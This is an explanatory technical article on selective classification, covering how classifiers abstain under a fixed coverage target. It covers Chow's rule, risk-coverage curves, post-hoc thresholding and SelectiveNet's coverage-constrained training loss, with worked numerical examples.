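# Training neural networks to abstain under a fixed coverage target

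## What does it mean for a classifier to abstain at a fixed coverage?

In machine learning, selective classification is the study of classifiers that can abstain, meaning they can return no answer for an input. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs. An ordinary classifier answers every time, even when its answer is little better than a guess. One that can abstain leaves some inputs to a person, a slower model or a further test, and ideally makes fewer mistakes on the rest. The engineer C. K. Chow studied the idea in 1957. Many papers call it the "reject option" and write "reject" for "abstain".

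A classifier's coverage is the fraction of inputs it answers, and its abstention rate is one minus coverage. A user can leave coverage unconstrained or fix a target in advance, such as answering 70% of inputs. With a fixed target, the user must still decide which 70% to answer and whether to train the classifier for that coverage.

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain on an input, ambiguity and novelty. An ambiguous input lies where the classes overlap, or where the model is too simple to tell them apart. A novel input resembles nothing in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate. Most of the methods described below target ambiguity.

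### Class probabilities and the data behind them

The last layer of a neural network classifier computes one raw number $z_k$ for each class $k$. The softmax function turns these numbers into class probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax turns raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 into about .67, .24 and .09, and the network answers with the class that has the largest value. People read these values as probabilities because they are positive and sum to 1, but softmax doesn't guarantee that answers with a probability of .9 are right 90% of the time.

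Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$. The loss is small when this probability is high. A large network can perform far better on its training examples than on new ones, so developers keep some data out of training. They use a validation set to choose among models, settings and training checkpoints, a calibration set to fix the threshold below which the classifier abstains, and a test set to measure the result.

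The calibration set has to be separate from the training set because networks tend to assign higher probabilities to examples they have trained on. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) took an ordinary network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and set its threshold so that it answered 70% of the training images. With the same threshold, it answered only 60% of the test images. A separate calibration set is easy to collect because it needs no correct labels when the threshold only has to hit a coverage, which depends only on the network's outputs.

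### Coverage, selective risk and the curve that joins them

Formally, a selective classifier is a pair $(f, g)$. The predictor $f$ produces an answer for every input $x$, and the selection function $g$ decides whether anyone sees it. When $g(x)$ is 1, the user receives the answer $f(x)$, and when it is 0, the classifier abstains.

In practice $g$ nearly always compares a selection score $s(x)$, higher for inputs more worth answering, with a threshold $\tau$: $g(x) = 1$ when $s(x) \ge \tau$. Coverage is the expected value of $g$, and selective risk is the average loss $\ell$ on the answered inputs:

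$$\phi(g) = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad R(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi(g)}.$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among the answers given, also called selective error. On a sample of 1,000 inputs, a classifier that answers 700 and gets 35 of those wrong has a coverage of 0.7 and a selective error of 5%.

Dividing by the coverage $\phi(g)$ prevents a classifier from lowering its selective risk just by abstaining more. Abstaining at random leaves the selective risk unchanged on average, and only a score that separates right answers from wrong ones lowers it.

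As $\tau$ decreases, coverage rises from near zero to one. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage over this range. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that coverage on $N$ examples without tied scores changes in steps of $1/N$. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which averages selective risk over all coverages, but a user with a fixed target needs only the risk at that coverage.

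### Three ways to pose the problem

Lower risk generally means lower coverage, so someone has to specify the trade-off between them. *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005) describes three ways to do so.

The oldest puts a price on abstention. If a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs $d$, the aim is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x) + d\,(1-g(x))\big].$$

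A classifier that knows the true class probabilities would follow Chow's rule and abstain whenever its chance of a mistake exceeds $d$, the penalty for abstaining. If there are two kinds of mistake with equal penalties, $d$ must be below 0.5, because otherwise the expected penalty for guessing by coin toss would be no higher than the penalty for abstaining.

Bounded abstention replaces the price with a target coverage $c$:

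$$\min_{f,g} R(f,g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi(g) \ge c.$$

Bounded improvement fixes the tolerable risk $r$ instead, and asks for as many answers as possible:

$$\max_{f,g} \phi(g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(f,g) \le r.$$

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved that all three problems have the same form of solution, which combines the best possible ordinary classifier with a selection function that abstains where the expected loss is highest. The choice among them therefore depends on whether the user can specify a penalty for abstaining, a target coverage or a target risk.

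The penalty for abstaining is often the hardest quantity to specify. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of setting one for an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. Pietraszek found in simulations that the penalty had a large effect on how many inputs the classifier left unanswered, so a poor guess can lead to very many abstentions or hardly any.

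A risk ceiling suits cases where someone has already decided how much error is acceptable. In their 2017 experiments, Geifman and El-Yaniv set a ceiling of 1% error on CIFAR-10 for a network that was about 93.5% accurate when it answered everything. Their algorithm sorted about 5,000 held-out images by score and ran a binary search for a threshold that would meet the ceiling with 99.9% probability. On another 5,000 images, the classifier answered 79% and got 0.9% of those wrong.

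### When a coverage target is the natural choice

A bank that scores loan applications could use bounded abstention. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to motivate abstention. A wrong answer either loses the bank money or denies credit to someone who deserved it, and a human banker can take over the difficult applications.

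Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications a day and employs ten reviewers who can each handle 30. Together they can review 300, so the classifier may abstain on at most 30% of its inputs and must answer the other 70%. Pietraszek argues more generally that the largest sustainable abstention rate is the rate of manual processing divided by the rate of arrival. If the bank instead set a penalty for each abstention and the classifier referred 400 applications a day, the backlog would grow by 100 a day. If it referred only 150, half of the reviewers' time would be wasted while the classifier made avoidable mistakes.

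If the same bank could buy reviews one at a time, it might prefer to set a price per abstention instead of a coverage target. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) derives the break-even cost of review for tasks such as credit scoring and fraud detection. Review is worthwhile as long as the cost per reviewed case is below the saving from avoided mistakes, averaged over all cases, divided by the abstention rate. If abstaining on 30% of applications saves $6 per application received, the bank can afford up to $20 per review. This assumes that reviewers are always right; their mistakes would add to the cost of each referral.

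Capacity limits of this kind are common in current work. In *PairAudit* (2026), people can check only a set number of a classifier's predictions. Its baseline has them start with the least confident predictions and stop at the limit, and its proposed method has them check the same number but selects them differently. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) sets a similar limit for checking language models' answers, allowing intervention on a set number out of $N$. In both papers, the whole pool is available at the start, so reviewers can fill their quota without a threshold. But a bank that must respond to each applicant on arrival has to set its threshold beforehand, so how closely coverage matches the target depends on how closely new applications resemble the calibration set.

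### Softmax response on ten inputs

The simplest selection score is the largest class probability, $s(x) = \max_k p_k$. Geifman and El-Yaniv named it softmax response in 2017, though practitioners had used it for years. Combined with a threshold it gives the standard recipe, post-hoc thresholding:

1. Train a network to answer everything.
2. Compute its softmax response on each input in the calibration set.
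3. Set $\tau$ at the $100(1-c)$-th percentile of those scores, which for a target of 0.7 means the 30th.
4. Abstain on any new input that scores below $\tau$.

The table uses an example of ten inputs ranked by softmax response, where the network misclassifies the inputs ranked 4, 8 and 10. Each row lowers the threshold just enough for the network to answer one more input. The last column gives what the selective error would be if the score ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

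| Coverage | Score of the last input answered | Its answer | Selective error | With perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | .99 | right | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | .97 | right | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | .95 | right | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | .90 | wrong | 25% | 0% |
| 0.5 | .85 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.6 | .80 | right | 17% | 0% |
| 0.7 | .70 | right | 14% | 0% |
| 0.8 | .65 | wrong | 25% | 13% |
| 0.9 | .60 | right | 22% | 22% |
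| 1.0 | .55 | wrong | 30% | 30% |

At full coverage the network gets 30% wrong. A target of 0.7 removes the three lowest-scoring answers, two of them mistakes, and the error falls to 14%. Lowering the target to 0.5 raises the error to 20%, because the two additional answers it removes were both right and the mistake at rank 4 remains. The error reaches zero only at 0.3. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) says only that risk will "usually" rise with coverage.

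Bounded abstention requires coverage of at least $c$, so a user with a target of 0.5 can answer more than five of these ten inputs. Because of the dip, answering seven would give more answers and fewer errors per answer than answering five. With only ten inputs, the dip could easily be an accident of the sample, so a user would want to confirm it on a much larger, labeled calibration set before relying on it.

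*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses the bound in the last column as its benchmark. If a classifier is right on a fraction $a$ of all inputs, perfect ranking gives no errors at any coverage up to $a$, and an accuracy of $a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. Here $a$ is 0.7, so the bank's target could in principle be met without a mistake. The confident error at rank 4 prevents this because it scores higher than some correct answers. To remove it by raising the threshold, the user has to withhold seven answers, four of which are correct.

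At a fixed coverage, only the order of the scores determines which inputs the network answers. The ten scores average .80 but the network is right 70% of the time, so it is overconfident. Scaling all the scores down would not change any decision, because the same seven inputs would still have the highest scores. *Auditing the Judge* makes the general point that any strictly increasing transformation of the score selects the same items when capacity is fixed.

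In practice, confidence scores may rank correct answers above errors well, poorly or in reverse. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) plots accuracy against coverage for 20 language models on 524 questions. The score came from two further prompts, which asked each model whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet on it. Accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 92.7% at full coverage to 98.7% at 0.3. For DeepSeek-R1 it fell from 85.3% at full coverage to 11.3% at 0.1. The answers DeepSeek-R1 withdrew were nearly all right and most of those it kept were wrong, so a threshold on its score would have held back correct answers and let errors through. The score has only four levels, which produces many ties, so the exact figures at low coverage deserve little weight, but the direction is clear.

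### Choosing among answers, or changing them

Post-hoc thresholding works on any trained network, and changing the coverage target only requires changing $\tau$. However, it cannot correct a wrong answer, such as the one at rank 4 in the table. The threshold only determines whether the network gives that answer or abstains.

Coverage-constrained training builds the target into the loss or the training procedure, so $f$ changes along with $g$. If the network will answer only 70% of inputs, mistakes on the other 30% do not count towards selective risk, and training can concentrate on the 70% it answers. The answer at rank 4 might then become correct, or its score might drop below the threshold. Hendrickx and colleagues argue that a predictor trained first on the full dataset gains nothing from the later decision to discard some inputs, whereas joint training could have left those examples out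 and avoided fitting outliers. Joint training is less flexible, however, since a new target may require retraining.

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv thought it reasonable to assume that the best results require training the classifier $f$ and the selection function $g$ together, and two years later they built SelectiveNet, which does this. They argue for joint training with the analogy of an exam that has ten questions, one per topic, of which students choose five to answer. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, Bob studies all ten, and the reader is asked to guess who gets the better grade. Alice's advantage depends on study time being scarce. A large network may have enough capacity to learn all ten topics, in which case it is much less obvious that dropping five would improve its answers on the others.

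## Is thresholding a finished classifier already the best one can do?

If a classifier has learned the true class probabilities, training it for a particular coverage cannot improve on thresholding it. The argument for this starts from the version of the problem with a penalty for abstaining, which Chow solved in the 1950s. But a real model may not learn the true probabilities, because it may be too simple to represent them or have too little data.

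### Chow's rule

Let $p(k \mid x)$ be the true probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$. Answering with class $k$ is a mistake with probability $1 - p(k \mid x)$, so the best answer is the most probable class. Statisticians call a classifier that always gives this answer the Bayes classifier. Its chance of error on $x$ is

$$\rho^*(x) = 1 - \max_k p(k \mid x).$$

If a mistake has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of $d$, the expected loss from answering $x$ is $\rho^*(x)$. The decision on one input doesn't affect the loss on any other, so the best policy chooses the option with the lower expected loss for each input. It answers when $\rho^*(x) < d$, abstains when $\rho^*(x) > d$, and can do either when they are equal. With $d = 0.2$, the classifier should answer an input whose top class has probability 0.85 and abstain on one whose top class has probability 0.75.

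Some papers scale the losses differently. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) assigns a loss of $K$ to a mistake and 1 to an abstention, which is equivalent to setting $d = 1/K$. With $K = 10$, the classifier should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right.

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) adds a way to compute the error rate from the abstention rate. Suppose a classifier answers only when its chance of error is below a threshold $d$. Raising the threshold slightly makes it answer more inputs, each with an error chance of about $d$. At a threshold of 0.2, answering another 1% of inputs therefore adds mistakes on 0.2% of inputs. Summing these increases as the threshold rises from zero gives the total error rate without any labels. The result is only as accurate as the classifier's probabilities, so it is too low for an overconfident network.

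### Why the target coverage changes only the threshold

With a target coverage, there is no penalty for abstaining to compare with $\rho^*(x)$, and the decisions are no longer independent, because answering one input uses up part of the quota. Franc and colleagues proved in two steps that the solution still has the same form.

If a pair $(f, g)$ meets the target, replacing $f$ with the Bayes classifier and keeping $g$ leaves coverage unchanged and does not increase the chance of error on any answered input. The Bayes classifier is therefore an optimal choice of $f$ for every coverage target.

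Now hold $f$ fixed and consider $g$. Write $\rho(x)$ for the conditional risk of $f$, meaning its expected loss on input $x$. Suppose $g$ answers a group of inputs with a 20% chance of error and abstains on an equally large group with a 10% chance. Swapping the two groups keeps coverage the same and removes mistakes, so $g$ was not optimal. An optimal $g$ leaves no such swap to make. It answers the inputs with the lowest risk first and stops when it reaches the target $c$:

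$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \rho(x) < \beta,\\ \kappa & \text{if } \rho(x) = \beta,\\ 0 & \text{if } \rho(x) > \beta, \end{cases} \qquad \kappa = \frac{c - P(\rho(x) < \beta)}{P(\rho(x) = \beta)}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the threshold and $\kappa$ is the probability of answering an input that lies exactly on it. Randomizing matters when many inputs share the same risk. Suppose a bank classifies applicants using a single yes-or-no question. 60% tick "yes" and the classifier errs on 5% of them, while 40% tick "no" and it errs on 20% of those. To answer exactly 70% with the fewest errors, the classifier must answer for everyone who ticked "yes" and a random quarter of the rest. If the risk varies continuously, hardly any inputs lie on the threshold, so $\kappa$ no longer matters.

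When abstention carries a penalty $d$, $\beta$ equals $d$. When risk is capped, $\beta$ rises until the average risk on the answered inputs reaches the cap. The classifier $f$ is the same in all three cases, so a developer who has the Bayes classifier and knows its conditional risk can move from 50% coverage to 90% by changing $\beta$. A network trained specifically for 50% coverage could at best match the Bayes classifier's accuracy on the answered inputs. Its predictions might differ on the other inputs, but the system withholds those predictions.

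Post-hoc thresholding approximates this rule by using a network's estimated probabilities in place of the true ones, which statisticians call a plug-in rule. When all mistakes carry the same loss, the estimated conditional risk is one minus the softmax response, so both scores rank inputs the same way. When losses differ, the rankings can differ too. Suppose missing a disease has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. For a patient with a 5% chance of disease, the better answer is "healthy", with an expected loss of 0.5. For a patient with a 60% chance, it is "ill", with an expected loss of 0.4. The softmax response is much higher for the first patient (0.95 against 0.60), although the second has the lower expected loss.

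### Setting the threshold without labels

*Consistency of plug-in confidence sets for classification in semi-supervised learning* (Denis and Hebiri, 2015) studies what happens when both the probabilities and the threshold come from data. Its two-class method is post-hoc thresholding with an unlabeled calibration set.

They proved that coverage then misses the target by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of unlabeled inputs. Quadrupling $N$ roughly halves this gap, however slowly the probability estimates improve. The selective risk also depends on those estimates, and it approaches the optimum faster when few inputs lie near the threshold.

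They also proved that, with the true probabilities, lowering the coverage never raises the selective risk. A dip like the one in the ten-input example above must therefore come from a faulty ranking or a small sample.

Their simulations show roughly how much poor estimates raise selective error. In one, each input has three features, and the labels are so noisy that even the Bayes classifier errs on 22% of inputs. Logistic regression is a linear model, and a random forest averages many decision trees. The table gives selective error, averaged over 100 runs.

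| Coverage | True probabilities | Logistic regression, 1,000 labels | Random forest, 1,000 labels | Random forest, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22% | 22% | 24% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 14% | 14% | 16% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 2% | 6% | 10% |

With 1,000 labels, the random forest is nearly as good as the Bayes classifier at full coverage, but at a coverage of 0.1 it makes three times as many mistakes. Estimates good enough to pick the right class can still rank inputs badly. Logistic regression does well even though the true relationship contains a square and a sine that a linear model cannot represent, so a misspecified model can lose very little.

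Denis and Hebiri's coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and it assumes that inputs rarely share a score. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) removes both restrictions. Its classifier divides the input space into small cubes and estimates one probability per cube. Many inputs therefore share a score, and the classifier decides at random whether to abstain near the threshold. To keep abstentions under the limit with high probability, it subtracts a safety margin of $\sqrt{72 \ln(4m)/m}$ from the limit, where $m$ is the number of unlabeled inputs.

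This margin is very conservative. With 10,000 unlabeled inputs it is about 28 percentage points, so a bank that allows 30% abstentions would get a classifier that abstains on about 2% of inputs. With a million inputs the margin is still 3 points. A practitioner who can tolerate a small overshoot would do better to use the plain percentile.

Learning the probabilities is harder than setting the threshold. If they vary smoothly over ten input features, the error bound for Shekhar and colleagues' estimates shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/12}$ in the number of labeled examples $n$, so halving it takes about 4,000 times as many labels. They also derived a lower bound for any method and concluded that theirs is close to the best possible in the worst case. When each abstention incurs a penalty, *Answer or Abstain* determines, up to constant factors, the lowest worst-case penalty that a learner can guarantee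 from a given amount of data. Photographs have thousands of pixels, and networks can learn from them only because real images are much more regular than the worst case. Worst-case theory therefore cannot show whether a particular network's probabilities are accurate enough for a threshold to suffice.

Because setting a penalty for abstaining is equivalent to setting a limit on the abstention rate, Shekhar and colleagues meet the limit by adjusting the penalty. They train a classifier with a penalty halfway between 0 and 0.5 and count its abstentions on unlabeled inputs. They raise the penalty if the classifier abstains too often, lower it if the classifier abstains too rarely, and repeat until the rate is just under the limit. On PIMA, a small set of diabetes records, this gave abstention rates very close to the limit. The drawback is that they must train a new classifier after each adjustment.

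### A good classifier with a bad selection score

A model of limited complexity can have a selection score that is a poor guide to when to abstain, even when its answers are as good as the model allows. *Learning with Rejection*, by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, gives an example with one feature and a linear predictor.

For example, suppose $x$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10. Labels are positive or negative with equal probability below 2, negative from 2 to 5, and positive above 5. The best linear predictor is $x - 5$. Its sign gives the predicted label, and its absolute value serves as its confidence. It misclassifies half of the inputs below 2, or 10% of all inputs.

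A user with a coverage target of 0.8 should abstain on inputs below 2 and would then see no mistakes. A threshold on $|x-5|$ removes the inputs from 4 to 6, all of which the predictor gets right, so the selective error rises from 10% to 12.5%. Lowering coverage further only widens the band around 5, and the inputs near 0, whose labels are coin tosses, are among the last to be removed.

A separate linear selection function that abstains when $x < 2$ fixes the problem without changing the predictor. This is consistent with the second step of the proof above, which works for any fixed classifier as long as the threshold applies to its true conditional risk. Franc and colleagues propose estimating that risk with a second model, trained to predict the finished classifier's loss on each input. The example is therefore evidence against one kind of confidence score, but it doesn't show whether the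 classifier itself needs retraining.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, compare learning $f$ and $g$ jointly with learning $f$ first and then $g$. In their experiments on three image datasets, with a penalty for abstaining, the two-stage method consistently beat earlier methods that add an extra class for abstention. Joint training only matched those earlier methods.

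They also show that putting abstention inside the classifier can make a limited model worse. In their example, inputs are spread evenly over a disc. One straight line separates inputs with random labels from inputs with predictable labels, and another divides the predictable inputs into two classes. A linear predictor with a separate linear selection function solves this exactly. A linear model with an abstention class has scores $u(x)$ and $-u(x)$ for the two classes and $v(x)$ for abstaining, so it abstains where $v(x) \ge |u(x)|$. The edge of that region bends where $u(x) = 0$, but the correct edge is straight, so no choice of linear scores solves the problem exactly.

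### A classifier that is best only at full coverage

Geifman and El-Yaniv look for the best pair $(f, g)$ among those that a given network architecture can produce. If the architecture cannot produce the Bayes classifier, the first step of the proof fails, because it substitutes that classifier for $f$. The best available $f$ may then depend on the coverage target, which is why changing the classifier itself could help.

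In the exam analogy, the Bayes classifier would be Bob with unlimited study time, and Alice could not beat him on any topic. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that more data doesn't turn a model into the Bayes classifier if the model can't express the true relationship.

A small example shows the effect. Inputs fall into three regions that hold 50%, 30% and 20% of them, and all inputs within a region are equally risky. The model can become one of two classifiers. Classifier A errs on 4%, 10% and 10% of the inputs in the three regions, and classifier B on 1%, 12% and 30%. Their error rates at full coverage are

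$$\begin{aligned} \text{A:}\quad & 0.5 \times 4\% + 0.3 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 7\%,\\ \text{B:}\quad & 0.5 \times 1\% + 0.3 \times 12\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 10.1\%. \end{aligned}$$

Ordinary training picks A. The table shows each classifier's selective error with the best possible selection function. It also includes a classifier C, which has error rates of 1%, 10% and 10%.

| Coverage | A | B | C |
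|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 5.7% | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| 0.8 | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| 0.9 | 6.7% | 7.9% | 5.0% |
| 1.0 | 7.0% | 10.1% | 5.5% |

At a coverage of 0.5, thresholding A gives four times as many errors as training for that coverage, which produces B. No selection score can remove this difference, because A is worse than B in the easiest region. A is better only above a coverage of about 0.845.

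If the model could also become C, ordinary training would choose it, and neither A nor B would beat it at any coverage. Thresholding C would then be enough, even though C still makes mistakes that a better model might avoid. More generally, thresholding is enough if one of the classifiers the model can become is at least as good as all the others on every kind of input, and ordinary training finds it.

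### Networks that fit all their training data

A large network can often classify every training example correctly, so A and B may be a poor model of the options available to it. Research on example weighting gives a more specific reason for doubt, because SelectiveNet multiplies each example's loss by the output of its selection function, so examples it is likely to abstain on count for less. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained deep networks with different weights on different examples. The weights affected the networks early in training, but the effect faded once the networks could separate the training data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern for pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, where networks trained with different weights ended up predicting the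 two classes in similar proportions.

The shape of the loss helps to explain this. Let the margin $m$ be the amount by which the raw output for the correct class exceeds the others. For large margins, cross-entropy behaves like $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ changes it to

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}.$$

A weight of 10 thus has the same effect as reducing the margin by 2.3. On data that the network can separate, margins keep growing during training, so a fixed shift of 2.3 matters less and less. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) found that weights keep their effect as margins grow if the loss instead falls as a power of the margin. With such a loss, a weight rescales the margin rather than shifting it by a fixed amount.

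*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) developed a theory of the fading and extended it to weights that the model learns during training, as in SelectiveNet. Even so, the results don't rule out an effect in SelectiveNet. A selection function can push some weights very close to zero, where $\ln w$ has no lower limit, and an example with a weight of exactly zero drops out of the loss. Byrd and Lipton also found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large network weights, and batch normalization, which rescales activations inside the network, restored some of the importance weights' influence. Geifman and El-Yaniv used batch normalization and weight decay, a close relative of L2 regularization. Any benefit of training for a coverage may therefore depend on settings that developers choose for other reasons, and on when they stop training.

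Networks that fit their training data can also still make mistakes on new inputs, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 networks did. Rabanser and Papernot compared a small network with two larger ones on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on StanfordCars, a set of car pictures. The larger networks came closer to the error that a perfect ranking would give, which suggests that capacity still mattered at these sizes. On CIFAR-100, averaging five separately trained networks, which needed no coverage target, narrowed the gap further by reordering the predictions.

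A network that classifies every training example correctly also provides little information about which examples to abstain on. All the losses are close to zero, so the selective loss is low for almost any choice of $g$. If training for a target coverage still helps such a network on new inputs, this is more likely because it changes what the network learns from limited data than because it saves capacity. The theory doesn't predict whether that change helps or hurts, since training on the examples the network abstains on may also help it learn features it needs for the rest.

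## How does SelectiveNet train a network to a coverage target?

SelectiveNet's loss function includes the target coverage $c$, so the user has to choose $c$ before training. This loss gives little weight to examples the network is likely to abstain on, so Geifman and El-Yaniv added a second output trained on all examples with equal weight.

### One body and three heads

Most of SelectiveNet is an ordinary network without its final layer. This main body can have any architecture that suits the data. It turns each input into a list of numbers, the representation, which had 512 entries in Geifman and El-Yaniv's image experiments. Three small groups of layers, or heads, take the representation as their input:

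- The prediction head computes the answer $f(x)$. For classification, it is a softmax layer with one output per class.
- The selection head computes a selection score $g(x)$. In the image experiments it has a hidden layer of 512 units and a single output, which a sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, squeezes into the range from 0 to 1.
- The auxiliary head computes a second answer $h(x)$ to the same question. It matters only during training, and developers discard it afterwards.

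The trained network answers when $g(x) \ge 0.5$ and abstains otherwise. This rule missed the target coverage on new images, so Geifman and El-Yaniv replaced 0.5 with a corrected threshold before measuring errors.

In the earlier formulas, $g$ was a yes-or-no decision. Training needs a score that varies smoothly instead, because it adjusts each weight based on how a slight change in that weight would affect the loss. A slight change usually leaves a yes-or-no decision the same, which gives no indication of how to adjust the weight.

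Salem, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* that, with the smooth score, the network never abstains during training. It only gives some examples more weight than others, so training does not match use. For instance, a network that scores every example at 0.8 has a coverage of 0.8 during training, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would answer everything. A network that scores 80% of examples at 1 and the rest at 0 has the same training coverage but would answer only 80% of examples.

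### The loss function

Take a batch of $m$ training examples. Let $\ell_i$ be the prediction head's cross-entropy loss on example $i$, and $g_i$ its selection score. The batch's coverage and selective risk are

$$\phi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i g_i, \qquad r = \frac{\sum_i g_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i g_i}.$$

The selective risk $r$ is a weighted average of the losses, with the selection scores as weights. The selective loss adds a penalty for falling short of the target:

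$$\mathcal{L}_{(f,g)} = r + \lambda \max(0,\, c - \phi)^2.$$

Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\lambda$ to 32, so a coverage shortfall of one percentage point adds 0.0032 to the loss, and a shortfall of ten points adds 0.32. They found this value large enough to maintain the constraint throughout training.

SelectiveNet does not penalize coverage above the target. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) explains that one-sided penalties are common when the aim is accuracy because a perfect ranking of examples is best at any coverage. The paper instead uses selection to improve calibration, or how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Too much coverage can hurt calibration, so the paper penalizes the squared difference from the target, whether coverage is above or below it. Training was stable at any sufficiently large $\lambda$, as Geifman and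 El-Yaniv had found, whereas training with a penalty that had no specific target was unstable and sensitive to $\lambda$.

The auxiliary head has an ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}_h$, the plain average over all examples in the batch. The full training loss mixes the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{(f,g)} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_h.$$

Geifman and El-Yaniv used $\alpha = 0.5$ in every experiment and did not tune it.

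### An abstention price that adjusts itself

To see which examples the network learns to answer, consider what happens to the selective loss when one score $g_i$ rises slightly. Coverage rises at a rate of $1/m$. The weighted average $r$ moves towards the loss of the example that gained weight:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial g_i} = \frac{\ell_i - r}{m\phi}.$$

While coverage is below $c$, the penalty changes at a rate of $-2\lambda(c-\phi)/m$. Adding the two gives

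$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{(f,g)}}{\partial g_i} = \frac{1}{m\phi}\Big[\ell_i - r - 2\lambda\phi(c-\phi)\Big].$$

Training moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss, so $g_i$ rises when

$$\ell_i < r + 2\lambda\phi(c-\phi).$$

This resembles Chow's rule, except that the right-hand side, which depends on coverage, replaces the fixed abstention penalty $d$. Within the range that matters in practice, the penalty rises as $\phi$ falls further below $c$, and the network learns to answer harder examples. The user therefore doesn't have to set an abstention penalty.

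Chow's rule uses the expected loss of an input, while this condition uses the actual loss on one labeled example. But the selection head does not receive the label, and it gives similar scores to inputs with similar representations, so their scores depend on whether their average loss is below the threshold. This average estimates the conditional risk that the optimal selection function would use, although the estimate is too low if the network has memorized its training labels.

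For example, a batch of four inputs might have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, so the prediction head gives the correct classes probabilities of about .90, .82, .61 and .14. If their selection scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, coverage is $2.8/4 = 0.7$ and the selective risk is $1.07/2.8 = 0.382$. With a target of 0.8, the penalty is $32 \times 0.1^2 = 0.32$.

The table shows each example's share of the weight in $r$ and the push on its score, which is the negative of the derivative above. It also gives the push for a target of 0.7, which the batch meets exactly.

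| Loss | Selection score | Share of weight | Push with $c = 0.8$ | Push with $c = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 32% | +1.70 | +0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 32% | +1.67 | +0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 29% | +1.56 | −0.04 |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 7% | +1.02 | −0.58 |

With a target of 0.8, the threshold below which an example's loss must fall for its score to rise is $0.382 + 64 \times 0.7 \times 0.1 = 4.86$. Every loss in the batch is below this threshold, so every score rises. With a target of 0.7, the threshold is just $r$. The scores of the two examples with losses above $r$ fall, which takes coverage below 0.7 and brings the penalty back. Without the penalty, the network could keep lowering $r$ by concentrating all the weight on the easiest example.

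If each score could take any value from 0 to 1, the loss would be lowest with the first three scores at 1 and the last at about 0.06. The selection head would then have separated the easy examples from the hard one almost completely, but coverage on the batch would be 0.765, slightly below the target of 0.8. This calculation lets $r$ change with the scores. If $r$ stayed fixed, the worst example's score would rise until the shortfall was about 0.03.

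Penalties of this kind usually leave such a gap. Geifman and El-Yaniv describe theirs as a variant of the interior-point method, which keeps a solution strictly inside the permitted region. Their penalty is zero inside that region and acts only outside it, so it resembles what textbooks call an exterior penalty. If $\ell^*$ is the loss of the examples on the borderline, the shortfall is

$$c - \phi = \frac{\ell^* - r}{2\lambda\phi}.$$

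With $\lambda = 32$ and coverage near 0.8, each unit of difference between $\ell^*$ and $r$ leaves coverage about two percentage points below the target. Doubling $\lambda$ roughly halves this shortfall.

The penalty dominates at the start of training. An untrained classifier with ten classes has a loss of about $\ln 10 = 2.3$ on every example, and an untrained selection head typically gives scores near 0.5. With a target of 0.8, training then raises the score of any example whose loss is below about 11.9. Nearly all scores therefore rise together, and differences between examples don't matter much until coverage approaches the target.

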